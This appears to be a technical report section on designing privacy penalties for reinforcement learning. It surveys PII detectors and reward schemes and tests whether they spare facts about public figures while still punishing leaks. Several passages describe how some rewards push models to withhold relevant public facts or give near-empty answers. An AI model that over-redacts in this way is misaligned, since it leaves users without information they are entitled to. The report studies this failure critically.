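*PII-Bench* (2025) similarly tests whether a system masks details irrelevant to the user's request. One of its smaller datasets contains professional profiles of 20 prominent AI researchers, taken from conference websites, institutional pages and publications. The annotators marked PII in these public profiles using the same categories as in the rest of the benchmark.

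The SPY benchmark, a synthetic set of medical consultations and legal questions, labels only information about the text's author as PII. If a patient gives her own phone number and her sister's, only her own counts. A detector that followed this rule would not flag a film star the patient mentions, but it would also miss the sister's number. A privacy penalty based on the rule would almost never apply to a chatbot's answers, because the chatbot is the author and has no phone number or diagnosis of its own.

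### OpenAI's Privacy Filter

Privacy Filter, which OpenAI released for anyone to download in April 2026, comes closer to what a privacy penalty needs. Six of its eight labels refer to private information: private_person, private_address, private_email, private_phone, private_url and private_date. The other two are account_number and secret, which covers passwords and similar credentials. Privacy Filter has no label for a public person, so a senator's name should count as background, like any ordinary word.

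According to OpenAI, Privacy Filter is better than traditional tools at distinguishing public information from information about private individuals. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) defines private_person as "the name of a private person", including usernames and handles that identify someone. The label definitions don't specify who counts as a private person, so it is unclear whether a town councillor does.

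#### How it labels a text

Privacy Filter began as a language model that generated text one token at a time. OpenAI replaced the part that predicts the next token with one that assigns labels, and changed the model so that it could use the words on both sides of each token. It has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only 50 million of them for any one token, which makes it small enough to run on a laptop. It labels a text in two steps:

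1. The model reads the text in a single pass and gives every token 33 scores. One score is for background. The other 32 are for the beginning, middle or end of each of the eight kinds of item, or for an item that is only one token long.
2. A decoder finds the sequence of labels with the highest total score, considering only sequences that are possible. "Clinton" can't be the end of a name, for example, unless a name has already begun.

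Developers can adjust the decoder to favour precision or recall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that labelling "Bill Clinton" as a private person scores 3.4 and labelling it as background scores 3.0, so the detector flags the name. A setting that subtracts 1 for starting a flagged item lowers the 3.4 to 2.4, and the name passes. The detector would still flag a private name that scored 5.0 against 3.0, but it would miss one that scored 3.4 against 3.0. The adjustment therefore helps separate public people from private ones only if the model already scores them differently.

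#### How much context it needs

Any difference in scores could come from the surrounding words, or from what the model learned about famous people before OpenAI turned it into a detector. Neither helps much when a short answer names a little-known official. De Bourcy and colleagues list "over-redaction of public entities" among the detector's possible mistakes when the local context is ambiguous, and OpenAI warns that limited context is a particular problem in short texts. An answer of just "Bill Clinton" has no local context, but a developer could at least add the words "US president" by running the detector on the question and answer together.

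One test in the model card suggests that Privacy Filter treats an unfamiliar name as private by default. De Bourcy and colleagues created 1,200 examples of a personal detail with no clue to what it was. The detector found 88.5% of the names but only 31.8% of the phone numbers. When a clue came just before the detail, as in "This is my home landline number", it found 99.4% of names and 91.9% of phone numbers. It could therefore flag any mayor whose name appears without such a clue.

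The context also has to be nearby. Each layer of the model covers at most 128 tokens on either side of a word. In another test, a user introduces a code word such as "marigold" for an account number and gives the number much later. The detector found fewer of these numbers as the distance between the code word and the number grew. A long biography that states someone's office in its opening paragraph might therefore do little to stop the detector from flagging the surname near the end.

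Results vary by language too. On synthetic text in 13 languages, Privacy Filter had its lowest precision (0.720) and recall (0.801) in Hausa. Those figures cover every type of PII, but they suggest the filter may do poorly on answers about the northern Nigerian singer whose press coverage is mostly in Hausa.

#### Changing the policy

A developer has to fine-tune Privacy Filter to change its definition of "private", though a little fine-tuning may be enough. On SPY, where only the author's details count as private, fine-tuning on 1% of the available training data raised precision from 0.414 to 0.888. Using 10% raised precision to 0.963 and recall from 0.795 to 0.960. The detector can therefore learn a different rule about whose information is private, but nobody seems to have published a similar test with a rule about public figures.

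OpenAI has fine-tuned a version for its own use that has separate labels for public and private information of the same type. An official state residence such as 10 Downing Street would be labeled public_address instead of private_address, without the need for a separate list of exceptions. The released version doesn't have these labels, and de Bourcy and colleagues report no scores for the internal one.

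On its main benchmark, a large synthetic dataset called PII-Masking-300k, Privacy Filter had precision of 0.940 and recall of 0.980. These scores can't show whether the detector tells public people from private ones, because de Bourcy and colleagues changed every first name, last name, title and username label to private_person for the test.

### An independent test on 32 benchmarks

In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (August 2026) tested the released version on 32 benchmarks in 14 languages, without fine-tuning it. The table gives the results for eight of the benchmarks.

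| Benchmark | Text | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI4Privacy | Synthetic PII | 0.862 | 0.849 |
| Nemotron-PII | Synthetic PII | 0.464 | 0.704 |
| Kiji, English | Customer support | 0.462 | 0.841 |
| Kiji, Spanish | Customer support | 0.538 | 0.805 |
| SPY, medical | Medical consultations | 0.324 | 0.818 |
| SPY, legal | Legal questions | 0.314 | 0.814 |
| Gretel, English | Financial documents | 0.638 | 0.490 |
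| MultiCoNER, English | Wikipedia sentences, people's names only | 0.677 | 0.281 |

On five of the seven PII benchmarks in the table, precision was between 0.31 and 0.54. By the benchmarks' own labels, then, between 46% and 69% of the flags were wrong. (Uppala advises engineers to expect 40–55% outside finance, which is lower than these results imply.)

Some of these flags are mistakes only because of how the benchmarks work, so they may be less alarming for a privacy penalty than they sound. On SPY, a flag on the patient's sister counts as wrong, even though she is a private person and Privacy Filter's definition covers her. Uppala also required exact boundaries, so marking "Dr Maria Keller" where the benchmark has "Maria Keller" counts as both a false alarm and a miss.

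Privacy Filter still did better than Presidio on every PII benchmark where Uppala compared them. On English customer support, for instance, its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 0.596, compared with 0.430 for Presidio. The last row of the table is more informative about public figures because the people in it are real.

### Did it miss the famous names or leave them alone?

On MultiCoNER, Privacy Filter flagged only 28% of the people's names in English. Uppala attributes this to domain shift, meaning encyclopedia sentences differ too much from the privacy-sensitive documents the detector was built for. That is plausible, but the low recall may also have a more favourable explanation.

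Uppala counted every person's name in the dataset as a private_person, but most of the people named are probably notable, at least by an encyclopedia's standards. *MultiCoNER v2* (2023) describes taking sentences from Wikipedia and labelling names whose links lead to Wikidata entries. *SemEval-2023 Task 2* (2023), the report on a competition that used the dataset, lists athletes as one class of person. *MultiCoNER* (2022) explains that the person label in the original version of the dataset came from Wikidata's category for humans.

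If Privacy Filter followed its own definition perfectly, it would flag hardly any of these names, and its recall on this test would be close to zero. On this reading, its 28% recall is roughly the share of public names it flagged by mistake, and it was right not to flag most of the other 72%. A detector that flags names by type might flag about 95% of public names in clean text, so 28% would be a large improvement.

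No one seems to have published a test of this reading, so it remains an inference. There are several reasons to doubt that it explains all the missing names.

The text itself is difficult. *SemEval-2023 Task 2* reports that the dataset's creators removed capitalization and punctuation so that systems couldn't rely on them. *IXA/Cogcomp at SemEval-2023 Task 2* (2023), by one of the competing teams, adds that some English sentences contain deliberate corruption in the names or in the words around them. Changes like these could hide a private name just as easily as a famous one. GLiNER, a general tool for finding names, still had an F1 score of 0.754 on the English sentences, so it must have found at least 60% of the names.

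Results in other languages are hard to explain either way. If Privacy Filter did not flag famous people because it had learned about them in training, it should probably skip them most often in English, the language it was presumably trained on most. But F1 was highest in English, at 0.40, and fell to 0.05 in Italian. A general weakness in Italian can't fully explain the low score, because the detector found 95.9% of the PII in the Italian part of PII-Masking-300k. The kind of text, the formatting and the fame of the people could each have contributed.

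Privacy Filter also misses names in files where most people are presumably private. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) tested tools for race-blind charging, in which software removes names and other signs of race from case files before prosecutors decide on charges. Privacy Filter missed at least one name in 66.6% of cases. The share of names it missed could be much lower, since a detector with an independent 95% chance of catching each name would still miss at least one in 64% of cases if each case contained 20 names. Some of the missed names may belong to police officers, who act in a public role. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat every missed name as a correct decision about a public figure.

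De Bourcy and colleagues found that PII-Masking-300k labels some text as PII that Privacy Filter was right not to flag, so some of the filter's apparent misses are correct. They tried using a reasoning model to identify these cases automatically, but it agreed with human reviewers only 85% of the time, so they didn't correct the labels. Separating these cases from real misses therefore takes careful human review.

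A developer could separate the explanations by running Privacy Filter on two copies of the MultiCoNER sentences, both with capital letters and punctuation restored, one with the real names and one with invented names. If Privacy Filter flagged many more of the invented names, that would suggest that it relies on having learned who is famous. If it flagged few names in either copy, the encyclopedic style might be making everyone look public, or the detector might work badly on such text. To check, the developer could put the same names into sentences about missed hospital appointments or unpaid rent, where a good detector should flag them all.

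### A celebrity in a private context

*Rescriber* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives a rule that depends on both the person and the situation. Rescriber is a browser extension that highlights personal details in a message before the user sends it to ChatGPT. The user can then replace a name with a placeholder, make a detail more general or leave it unchanged.

The detector is a language model given a list of categories and a short instruction that limits detection to information about "a real person not in a public context". Zhou and colleagues say it generally shouldn't flag the name of a celebrity such as Taylor Swift. But if Sam Altman sends an email to a colleague, it should flag his name, although he runs OpenAI and is well known. By contrast, the image filter by Sun and colleagues lets through a picture of any celebrity the model can recognise, whatever the picture shows.

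Rescriber's rule fits contextual integrity better than an exemption for famous people. It could allow a minister's name in an answer about how she voted and still flag it in a summary of her private messages. A developer can also revise the rule by editing a sentence, but would have to retrain Privacy Filter to change its policy.

"Public context" is still vague. A model might decide that several hundred news stories about a kidnapping victim make a public context and not flag her name, so the instruction would need examples of such cases.

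The available scores say little about whether models apply the rule correctly. Zhou and colleagues tested detection on 240 samples from AI4Privacy:

| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Rescriber with GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Rescriber with Llama3-8B | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Presidio | 0.69 | 0.68 |

Both versions of Rescriber were far more precise than Presidio, but the people in AI4Privacy are invented, so the samples barely test the celebrity rule. GPT-4o and Llama3-8B are also old models, and newer ones may follow such an instruction more reliably.

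The 12 people who tried Rescriber in interviews cared more about catching everything than about avoiding false alarms, which makes sense when a user can dismiss a false alarm with a click. A privacy penalty can't tolerate the same mistakes, because nobody checks each flag during training before it lowers the reward.

### Labels based on relationships

A developer can train a detector on examples in which some names, numbers and addresses should stay and others should be removed, instead of describing the rule in a prompt. Good examples are hard to get. *ReCoPII* (Lee, October 2026) generates them from the relationships between the people, organisations and details in a document.

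One of Lee's synthetic financial documents mentions two bank accounts, one where an employee receives her pay and one where customers pay the company. Both account numbers have the same type and the same kind of link to the same company. The employee's number should be removed and the company's can stay, because of what the document says each account is for.

Lee represents such a document as a network. Each link between two items gets a label that says whether it reveals something about an individual. If an item has n links and p of them are private, then

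keep the item if n > 0 and p = 0; otherwise, mask it.

An item with no links gets masked, so the rule treats unexplained details as private by default.

The dataset contains 1,857 synthetic Korean documents covering careers and education, contracts, finance, law, medicine and customer support. GPT-4o-mini planned and wrote extra sentences containing details that could stay in the text, such as a customer-service number. Ordinary code filled in the names and numbers, and GPT-5-mini then checked the links without seeing the intended labels.

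#### Whether people agree with the labels

Four members of the project judged a sample of the labelled items without seeing the labels, and they agreed with 88% of the decisions to keep an item. Lee also labelled additions to the same source documents by SPY's rule, which depends on who wrote the document. The reviewers agreed with only 26% of the decisions to keep one of these additions and couldn't decide on another 42%. The author's identity is a poor guide. In a contract, for example, the other party's phone number is personal even though that party didn't write the document.

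Labels that follow the author can also be too easy to learn. Lee trained classifiers that were given only an item and its type, without the surrounding text. They scored about 97 out of 100 on a combined measure of accuracy for both decisions when the documents were labelled in SPY's style. They scored between 80 and 83 on ReCoPII's documents, and adding the sentence that contained the item raised this to more than 98. A detector may therefore do well on SPY-style labels while hardly using context, so there is reason for caution about Privacy Filter's rapid improvement on the original SPY.

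#### How well the trained detectors work

Lee trained five detectors to find PII and decide what to mask, and measured two kinds of error. Over-masking is the share of harmless mentions that the detector at least partly hid. Leakage is the share of sensitive mentions that it left at least partly visible. During development, Lee accepted only settings with leakage of 1.5% or less on a separate set of documents. Four detectors met this limit in all their runs, and the fifth failed in five of its six runs.

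The four successful detectors wrongly masked at most 5.04% of harmless mentions and leaked at most 4.18% of sensitive ones, on items whose labels at least three of the four reviewers had confirmed. Detectors that masked everything they found hid nearly all of the harmless mentions. These results are strong evidence that training can teach a detector to treat two items of the same type differently, although the test included only 238 harmless mentions.

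Prompting a general model worked less well. With three examples in its prompt, GPT-4o-mini over-masked 30% of harmless mentions and leaked 36% of sensitive ones. More than half of that leakage came from the detector that supplied its candidates, and stronger models might do better. Still, this is a reason to test a rule like Rescriber's before relying on it.

The trained detectors were also less accurate on 402 documents that a separate process wrote from scratch. Over-masking rose to between 11% and 34%, while leakage stayed below 5%. Almost all of the harmless details in the main test were in sentences that Lee's method had added, so a detector could have learned to recognise those sentences.

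#### Why this says little about famous names

ReCoPII's harmless details are mostly things like company phone numbers, work email addresses and department names. In the whole dataset, only 58 name entities are labelled "keep", and 2,667 are labelled "mask". A detector that masked every name would therefore handle about 98% of them correctly. If the 58 were spread evenly, only about 13 would be in the main test set of 404 documents, too few to affect the overall scores much.

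Some of the 58 aren't famous either, because Lee also included fictional people in hypothetical examples. One of the real people is John Kindervag, who proposed the zero trust security model. A letter recommending a job candidate cites his idea, so his name can stay, while the candidate's name is masked. Lee keeps a public person's name only if the document supports keeping it. The rule is sensible, but all the documents are synthetic and in Korean, and the results don't show how well a detector would apply it to presidents, athletes or mayors in a chatbot's answers.

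The rule would also need to change for people who are only partly public, because one private link is enough to mask an item throughout a document. In the example with the two bank accounts, the rule masks the company's name because some of its other links are private. If a document covered both the councillor's library vote and her fertility treatment, the rule would mask her name in both places. The labels on individual links would be more useful for a privacy penalty, because the link between her and the vote can be harmless even when the link between her and the treatment is private.

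## How can the reward spare public facts and still punish leaks?

Suppose that a model gives four answers to the question of who was US president in 1995:

- "Bill Clinton."
- "A Democrat from Arkansas."
- Clinton's name and his private phone number.
- Clinton's name and a test result from his confidential medical file.

A good reward would rank the bare name highest and both leaks lowest, but a flat penalty doesn't. Suppose naming Clinton earns a task score of 1, the vague answer earns 0.4, the detector marks names and phone numbers, and λ is 0.8. The bare name then gets a reward of 0.2, below the vague answer's 0.4. The medical leak also gets 0.2, because the detector marks only the name in it.

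A developer could stop penalising names, exempt the names that an answer needs, list what each answer should and shouldn't contain, or base the score on human judgements. Each method can score the bare name higher than the vague answer, but each can fail in a different way.

### Stop penalising names

The simplest fix is to keep the detector and ignore its name flags. The reward then deducts λ only for structured identifiers such as phone numbers, email addresses, passport numbers and bank details. Cisco's 12-category detector from October 2026 would allow this.

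The answer with only the name now gets 1, and the answer with the phone number gets 0.2. The developer doesn't have to decide who is famous, so naming a small-town mayor lowers the reward no more than naming a president does. The penalty would also apply to the leak that Zhang and Mireshghallah measured, since an Enron email address is a structured identifier. Some false positives remain, such as the mayor's office number, but a list of official contact details could remove many of them.

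But the medical leak also gets a reward of 1, as it would if it concerned a private person. This reward ignores the name in "Maria Keller had fertility treatment last spring", and the rest of the sentence is ordinary prose that matches no pattern.

*Need to Know* gives some idea of how much a detector based on types can miss. It tested ways to strip private details from queries before they leave the user's device for GPT-4o. A peanut allergy, for instance, is relevant to a request for hiking snack ideas but not to a request for a script to rename files. After Presidio redacted the queries on general topics, 89.6% still disclosed at least one sensitive detail that the task didn't need. Presidio also removes names, so a reward that ignored names would probably catch even less.

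### Exempt what the answer needs

An allow list of famous names would spare Clinton, but it has the problems with namesakes and outdated entries described earlier. If a developer uses one, the list should exempt only the name, so that a phone number in the same answer still lowers the reward. The medical leak would still get 1.

A more flexible approach is to exempt whatever the task requires. *Need to Know* did this in the reward for its query rewriter. Each training query came with two lists, one of essential pieces of text and one of sensitive pieces that the task didn't need. The reward works in three steps:

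1. Remove from the sensitive list anything that shares wording with an essential piece.
2. If the rewrite still discloses anything on the sensitive list, set the reward to −1. The check looks for the same words and for a close match in meaning.
3. Otherwise, set the reward to ρ^α × a brevity factor, where ρ is the share of essential pieces that the rewrite keeps and α is a number between 0 and 1.

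The first step would protect Clinton's name. Suppose a developer adapts this reward to factual answers, and the name is on both lists because a detector marked it and the question asks for it. The first step takes the name off the sensitive list. The bare name then gets 1, the vague answer gets 0, and both leaks get −1 if the phone number and the test result are on the sensitive list. These widely spaced scores put the answers in the right order.

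The exponent α makes the first few essential pieces worth more than the last. If α were 0.5, the first of the twelve astronauts who walked on the Moon would add 0.29 to the reward and the twelfth would add 0.04. The complete list would still earn the most, whereas with a penalty for each name, the highest-scoring answer could name nobody. The brevity factor stops the model from padding its rewrites. It stays at 1 up to a target length and falls to 0.37 at twice that length, so a developer would need to set generous target lengths for history questions.

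*Need to Know* also retrained the model without parts of the reward. With the full reward, rewrites of medical exam questions kept 71.0% of the essential pieces. Without the credit for keeping them, that fell to 29.9%, because nearly empty rewrites had become the safest choice. Without the privacy term, the share of general queries that leaked something rose from 8.0% to 49.7%. So removing the penalty for public names may not be enough. If a vague answer gets nearly the full task score, the reward should also give credit for including the name.

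The 8.0% probably makes the model look better than it is, because it comes from much the same matching test the model learned to pass. When GPT-4o-mini judged the rewrites, it found at least one kind of leak in 68.4% of them, compared with 86.2% for Presidio. The most common kind was a combination of details that could together identify someone, which a check on one piece of text at a time is likely to miss.

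The exemption can also cover too much. If the sensitive list contains "Clinton's test result", a literal reading of the first step would exempt the whole phrase because it shares a word with "Bill Clinton". A developer could avoid this by exempting only the matching words. As with *CAPID*, a user could also get the mayor's home address just by asking for it, so the developer has to decide in advance that some types of fact never qualify for the exemption.

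The −1 gives an answer that leaks one detail the same score as an answer that leaks ten. If all the answers in a group leak something, they all get −1 and the model learns nothing from that group.

### List what to include and what to leave out

Lan and colleagues call their method CI-RL, short for contextual integrity reinforcement learning. As a formula, their reward is

R = |A present| / |A| − |D present| / |D|

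where A is the set of required keywords, D is the set of restricted ones, and "present" means that they appear in the answer. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

They trained on 590 examples, used 66 to choose the best version of each model, and tested on 73. They call the share of answers with no restricted keyword "integrity" and the share with every required keyword "utility". The table gives both for two of their models, along with the share of answers that met both conditions.

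| Model | Integrity | Utility | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.9% → 75.0% | 62.5% → 67.2% | 29.7% → 48.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 51.6% → 78.1% | 67.2% → 64.1% | 37.5% → 50.0% |

The changes in utility amount to two or three test examples, so with one training run per model they could easily be chance. The gains in integrity are far too large to be chance.

For the Clinton question, the required set might contain "Clinton" and the restricted set might contain the phone number and the test result. The next table compares the rewards so far. It uses λ = 0.8 in the first three rows and assumes the *Need to Know* answers are within the length target.

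| Reward | Bare name | Vague answer | Name and phone number | Name and test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat penalty on names and phone numbers | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Penalty on structured identifiers only | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Allow list of famous names | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 |
| *Need to Know* | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| CI-RL | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Under CI-RL, an answer that leaks one of two restricted items still scores better than the vague answer. A longer restricted list reduces the penalty for each leak. If the list had ten items, the answer with the phone number would score 0.9. With the same list, a model that could add one of two required facts only by also leaking a restricted item would gain 0.5 and lose 0.1.

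A developer can give the two fractions different weights, and Lan and colleagues tried five combinations on the 7B model. Integrity was highest, at 82.8%, when restricted items had four times the weight of required ones. But it was also higher when restricted items had half the weight of required ones (78.1%) than when the weights were equal (75.0%). That result is hard to explain by the weights and probably reflects differences between runs, so a developer would need a bigger test to tune the weights.

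The keyword lists are the weak point. In one printed example, Sophia asks her assistant to book a restaurant table for a private event. One restricted keyword is "private", which stands for a chat with a friend, so a good message to the restaurant would lose reward for mentioning the private event. The keyword for her medical notes is "Diabetes_Management_DrLee", so a message telling the restaurant she had diabetes would lose no reward. The same matching would give full credit to "Hillary Clinton" if the required keyword were "Clinton".

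The model isn't penalized for including anything that is on neither list. This works well for George H. W. Bush, whose name can appear in a fuller answer. But the model can also name a private person without penalty if whoever wrote the lists didn't think of them.

Other researchers found worse results for helpfulness than the original paper reported. *PrivacyAlign* trained three other small models with CI-RL and tested them as agents that write messages on a user's behalf. Leaks fell in all three, but the share of responses that left out something important rose from 49.4% to 54.4%, from 41.2% to 54.2% and from 53.4% to 61.5%. Lan and colleagues' 7B model also omitted more when it summarised meetings. It revealed the secret in 30% of summaries instead of 80%, but left out information it should have included in 15% instead of 10%.

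### Score answers with human judgements

People can explain why a detail is sensitive, which keywords don't record. *PrivacyAlign* contains 1,350 invented scenarios in which an agent has to write an email, a chat message or a post using information from files and earlier conversations. It also includes 3,516 annotations from 599 people. Each annotator compared two responses to the same task, marked whether either leaked something sensitive or left out something relevant, chose the better response and explained why.

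*PrivacyAlign* turned these annotations into a reward in two ways. The first method trained a reward model on the preferences and leak labels. The second used an untrained model as the judge and put each scenario's annotations, including the written explanations, into its prompt. In both cases, the model compared new responses in pairs, and a response's reward was its average margin over the others in its group. The table gives the results for Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model.

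| Reward used in training | Leaked | Left out something relevant | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| CI-RL | 38.3% | 61.5% | 21.9% |
| Trained reward model | 27.8% | 62.4% | 26.1% |
| Untrained judge with annotations | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |

The trained reward model reduced leaks the most, partly by making the agent withhold more. Its training left out the labels for omissions because annotators had marked too few omissions to provide a reliable signal. The model still predicted the annotators' verdicts on 83% of test pairs, so a developer who checked only its accuracy would have had little warning that it encouraged withholding. A reward based on human privacy judgements can therefore still encourage over-redaction if its training includes the labels for leaks but not those for missing information.

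The judge with annotations did best in all three model families. But the two models that scored the final test were also given human annotations, which may favour a reward that works the same way. The trained models were still far from reliable. GPT-5.5, without this training, avoided both leaking private information and withholding public facts in 63.2% of its responses.

For the Clinton question, annotators might compare "Bill Clinton." with "A Democrat from Arkansas." and mark the second as leaving out the name. The judge would then have a reason to prefer new answers that name him. In a question about a kidnapping, annotators could mark the victim's new surname as a leak and explain that she had changed it to escape attention, a reason no notability test would provide.

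Whether the reward can do both depends on which pair of responses the annotators see. In *PrivacyAlign*, they didn't see the agent's files, so they mostly noticed an omission when the other response contained the missing fact. If both responses avoided Clinton's name, annotators in a similar process might not notice the omission. A developer should make sure that at least one response in each pair gives the name.

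The method needs annotations for every training question, but not for every answer. The training scenarios in *PrivacyAlign* had about 2.5 annotators each. At that rate, 1,000 factual questions would need about 2,500 annotations, which the judge could then use to score all 16,000 sampled answers. The comparisons would take a lot of compute, because checking every pair among 16 answers in both orders requires 240 judgements per question. *PrivacyAlign* sampled four responses to each task, which requires 12 judgements per task.

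*PrivacyAlign* has a safeguard that would need to change for short factual answers. To stop agents from avoiding leaks by writing almost nothing, it subtracts up to 4 points from any response shorter than half the average length of the two responses that the annotators saw. If those two were "Bill Clinton." and "Bill Clinton, who had beaten George H. W. Bush in 1992.", the minimum would be 3.25 words. The bare name would then lose about 1.5 points, while "A Democrat from Arkansas" would lose nothing.

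### How steeply the penalty should rise

Two further studies concern the shape of the penalty. Hui, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *PrivacyPAD*, trained a small model to decide which sentences of a user's query a remote model may see. Like *Privacy-R1*, they squared the leaked share of the PII:

R = task gain − λ × (share of PII leaked)²

At the default λ of 5, the penalty is 0.05 for leaking one item out of ten and 5 for leaking all ten. Compared with a linear penalty, this squared penalty reduced the share of queries that leaked more than 80% of their PII from 16.2% to 1.1%, with almost no change in quality. This makes it attractive for preventing bulk leaks, such as a list of patients.

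The squared penalty would punish correct short answers about public figures. If "Bill Clinton" is the only item the detector can mark, naming him counts as leaking 100% of the PII, and the correct answer gets a reward of 1 − 5 = −4. The reward therefore has to exclude public names from the count before squaring.

Hui and colleagues also varied λ. Raising it from 1 to 20 cut leakage from 15.5% to 1.2%, but it also cut the share of responses that matched the quality of an unprotected model from 90.1% to 79.2%. A single λ sets how cautious the model is overall, so no value of it will make the model withhold private details about patients while still stating public facts about presidents.

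In *MosaicLeaks*, a classifier estimates the probability that a batch of the research agent's web searches leaks something, and the penalty is the amount by which that probability exceeds 0.5. A probability of 0.4 brings no penalty, while 0.9 brings a penalty of 0.4. After training, the agent leaked in 6.5% of tasks, down from 34.0%, and completed 58.1% of tasks, up from 48.7%.

The *MosaicLeaks* reward also penalises each batch of searches for what it adds to earlier ones. For the former child actor who became a nurse, a similar penalty could apply only to the statement that connects her films to her hospital, rather than to the whole answer.

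*MosaicLeaks* also tested removing every named entity from the trained agent's searches. Leakage fell to 1.1%, but task completion also fell, to 52.6%. This roughly indicates how much a blanket ban on names can hurt performance, although the test removed the names of companies and places as well as people, and only from searches, not answers.

None of these five papers seems to report a separate test on public figures. The printed examples in Lan and colleagues' paper are about invented private people, and *PrivacyAlign* contains no real person's data. *Need to Know* and Hui and colleagues' paper deal with what users reveal in their own queries, and *MosaicLeaks* deals with company secrets. The five papers provide evidence that a reward can distinguish necessary details from unnecessary ones, but we can only guess whether this would carry over to presidents and mayors.

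### When to penalise a doubtful disclosure

The cut-off of 0.5 in *MosaicLeaks* would make sense for a privacy penalty if missing a leak were as bad as penalising an acceptable fact, but one mistake is usually worse than the other. Let p be the probability that a disclosure is improper, C_leak the harm from letting an improper disclosure pass, and C_loss the harm from penalising an acceptable one.

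Penalising is a mistake only if the disclosure was acceptable, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_loss. Letting the disclosure pass is a mistake only if it was improper, so its expected cost is p × C_leak. The reward should therefore penalise when

p × C_leak > (1 − p) × C_loss

which rearranges to

p > C_loss / (C_loss + C_leak)

If a leak is nine times as bad as a needless penalty, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. The reward should then penalise any disclosure with more than a 10% chance of being a leak, even if it is probably fine.

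The costs depend on the type of fact, so the threshold should too. The figures below are illustrative.

| Type of fact | Cost of a leak compared with a needless penalty | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Home address | 99 times | 1% |
| Health | 9 times | 10% |
| Office held | One quarter | 80% |

A user who can't get the address of a historic house from a chatbot can find it on the museum's website. If the address belongs to a politician's family, they may have to move, and nobody can make strangers forget it. For an office, the costs are the other way round. An answer that won't name the mayor is useless to someone who wants to write to her, while wrongly disclosing that someone holds a public office seldom does much harm. (An intelligence officer working under diplomatic cover would be an exception.)

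A single 10% threshold would cause errors in both directions. An address with a 5% chance of being private would pass, although that is five times its own threshold. A statement that someone is mayor would lose reward if the pipeline gave it only an 85% chance of being acceptable.

The same rule helps with the 100 doubtful statements about partly public people, of which 20 were harmful. If the pipeline knows nothing else, p is 20% for every statement, so at a threshold of 10% it should penalise them all. Checking for a known public role splits them into two groups:

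- 64 statements match a role, and 4 of them are harmful. Here p is about 6%, so they should pass.
- 36 statements match no role, and 16 of them are harmful. Here p is about 44%, so they should lose reward.

Treating people as public within their known role produces 20 needless penalties and 4 leaks. If one leak is as bad as nine needless penalties, these errors have a weighted total of 56, compared with 80 for penalising everything and 180 for penalising nothing. The role policy has the lowest total whenever a leak is between 1.25 and 15 times as bad as a needless penalty, so the developer doesn't need to know the exact ratio.

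A flat penalty on names does badly by this standard. In the earlier example of factual answers, only 5% of the flagged names belonged to private people. Even if naming a private person were always improper, penalising every name would be worthwhile only if a leak were more than 19 times as harmful as a needless penalty.

#### Where the probability comes from

A detector's confidence score can't serve as p because it measures only how likely a piece of text is to be a name. The share of human annotators who call something a leak is closer to p, and *PrivacyAlign* used that share as a training target for its reward model. But with three annotators, the share can only be 0, a third, two thirds or 1, which is too coarse for a threshold of 1%. A fixed rule with a short list of exceptions works better for home addresses.

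A judge model can give finer estimates, but the developer has to check them against human judgments. When the judge gives disclosures about a 10% chance of being improper, human reviewers should find that roughly one in ten is. If they find three in ten, the judge is underestimating the risk, and a 10% threshold will let through many disclosures that it should stop.

#### How much to deduct

The threshold determines whether the penalty applies, and λ determines its size. Suppose a user asks for the mayor's home address, and the grader gives 1 for the right address and 0 for a refusal. With λ at 0.5, disclosing the address still earns 0.5 more than refusing. For refusing to earn more, the penalty for an address has to be greater than 1, or the grader has to stop giving credit for it.

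Under a flat penalty, a λ that high would also have stopped the model from naming presidents. With separate thresholds, the developer can set a high λ for addresses without touching names:

R = task score − sum of λ_k over the disclosures that exceed their threshold

where λ_k is the penalty for a disclosure of type k. Structured identifiers can come from an ordinary detector, names that the question requires can be exempt, and a judge can estimate p for health and family matters. This combination is a proposal, and nobody seems to have trained a model with it.

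### Checks during training

Developers usually test a model at intervals during training, and *Need to Know* did so every 80 steps. A developer using a privacy penalty could include the paired questions about public and private people in each test. With 100 questions about public figures, a score of 92% has a margin of error of about five points, so a dip at one interval may be due to chance. A steady fall over several intervals is more worrying, especially if it starts with mayors and other lesser-known public figures.

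The developer should also use these results to choose which version of the model to keep. *PrivacyAlign* chose the version with the most responses that neither leaked nor left out something relevant. A developer who looked only at leaks would have preferred the Nemotron model trained with the reward model, which leaked 0.8 points less often than the one trained with annotations but left out relevant information 11 points more often.

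People should also read a random sample of the answers that lost reward, sorted by type of fact, mark whether each disclosure was improper, and compare the results with the thresholds. If fewer than 80% of the penalised statements about offices were improper, the penalty on those statements does more harm than good. For home addresses, the penalty can be worth keeping even if most of the penalised disclosures were not improper.

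Penalised disclosures need to be reviewed repeatedly during training, because the penalty becomes less accurate as the model learns to avoid leaks. Suppose that the reward initially penalises 100 disclosures in a batch, of which 60 are leaks and 40 are acceptable mentions of public figures. If the model learns to avoid nine tenths of the leaks but keeps naming public figures, the next review will show 6 leaks and 40 acceptable mentions. The share of penalties that are correct has fallen from 60% to 13%, although the detector hasn't changed. From then on, the penalty mostly trains the model not to name public figures.

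Reviewers also need to sample unpenalised answers, because any leaks the penalty missed will be there. Some of what they find may not be on any list of private details. In 6.6% of its rewrites, the *Need to Know* model added a sensitive detail that the user hadn't mentioned, such as a pet Chihuahua in a question about a child's heart.
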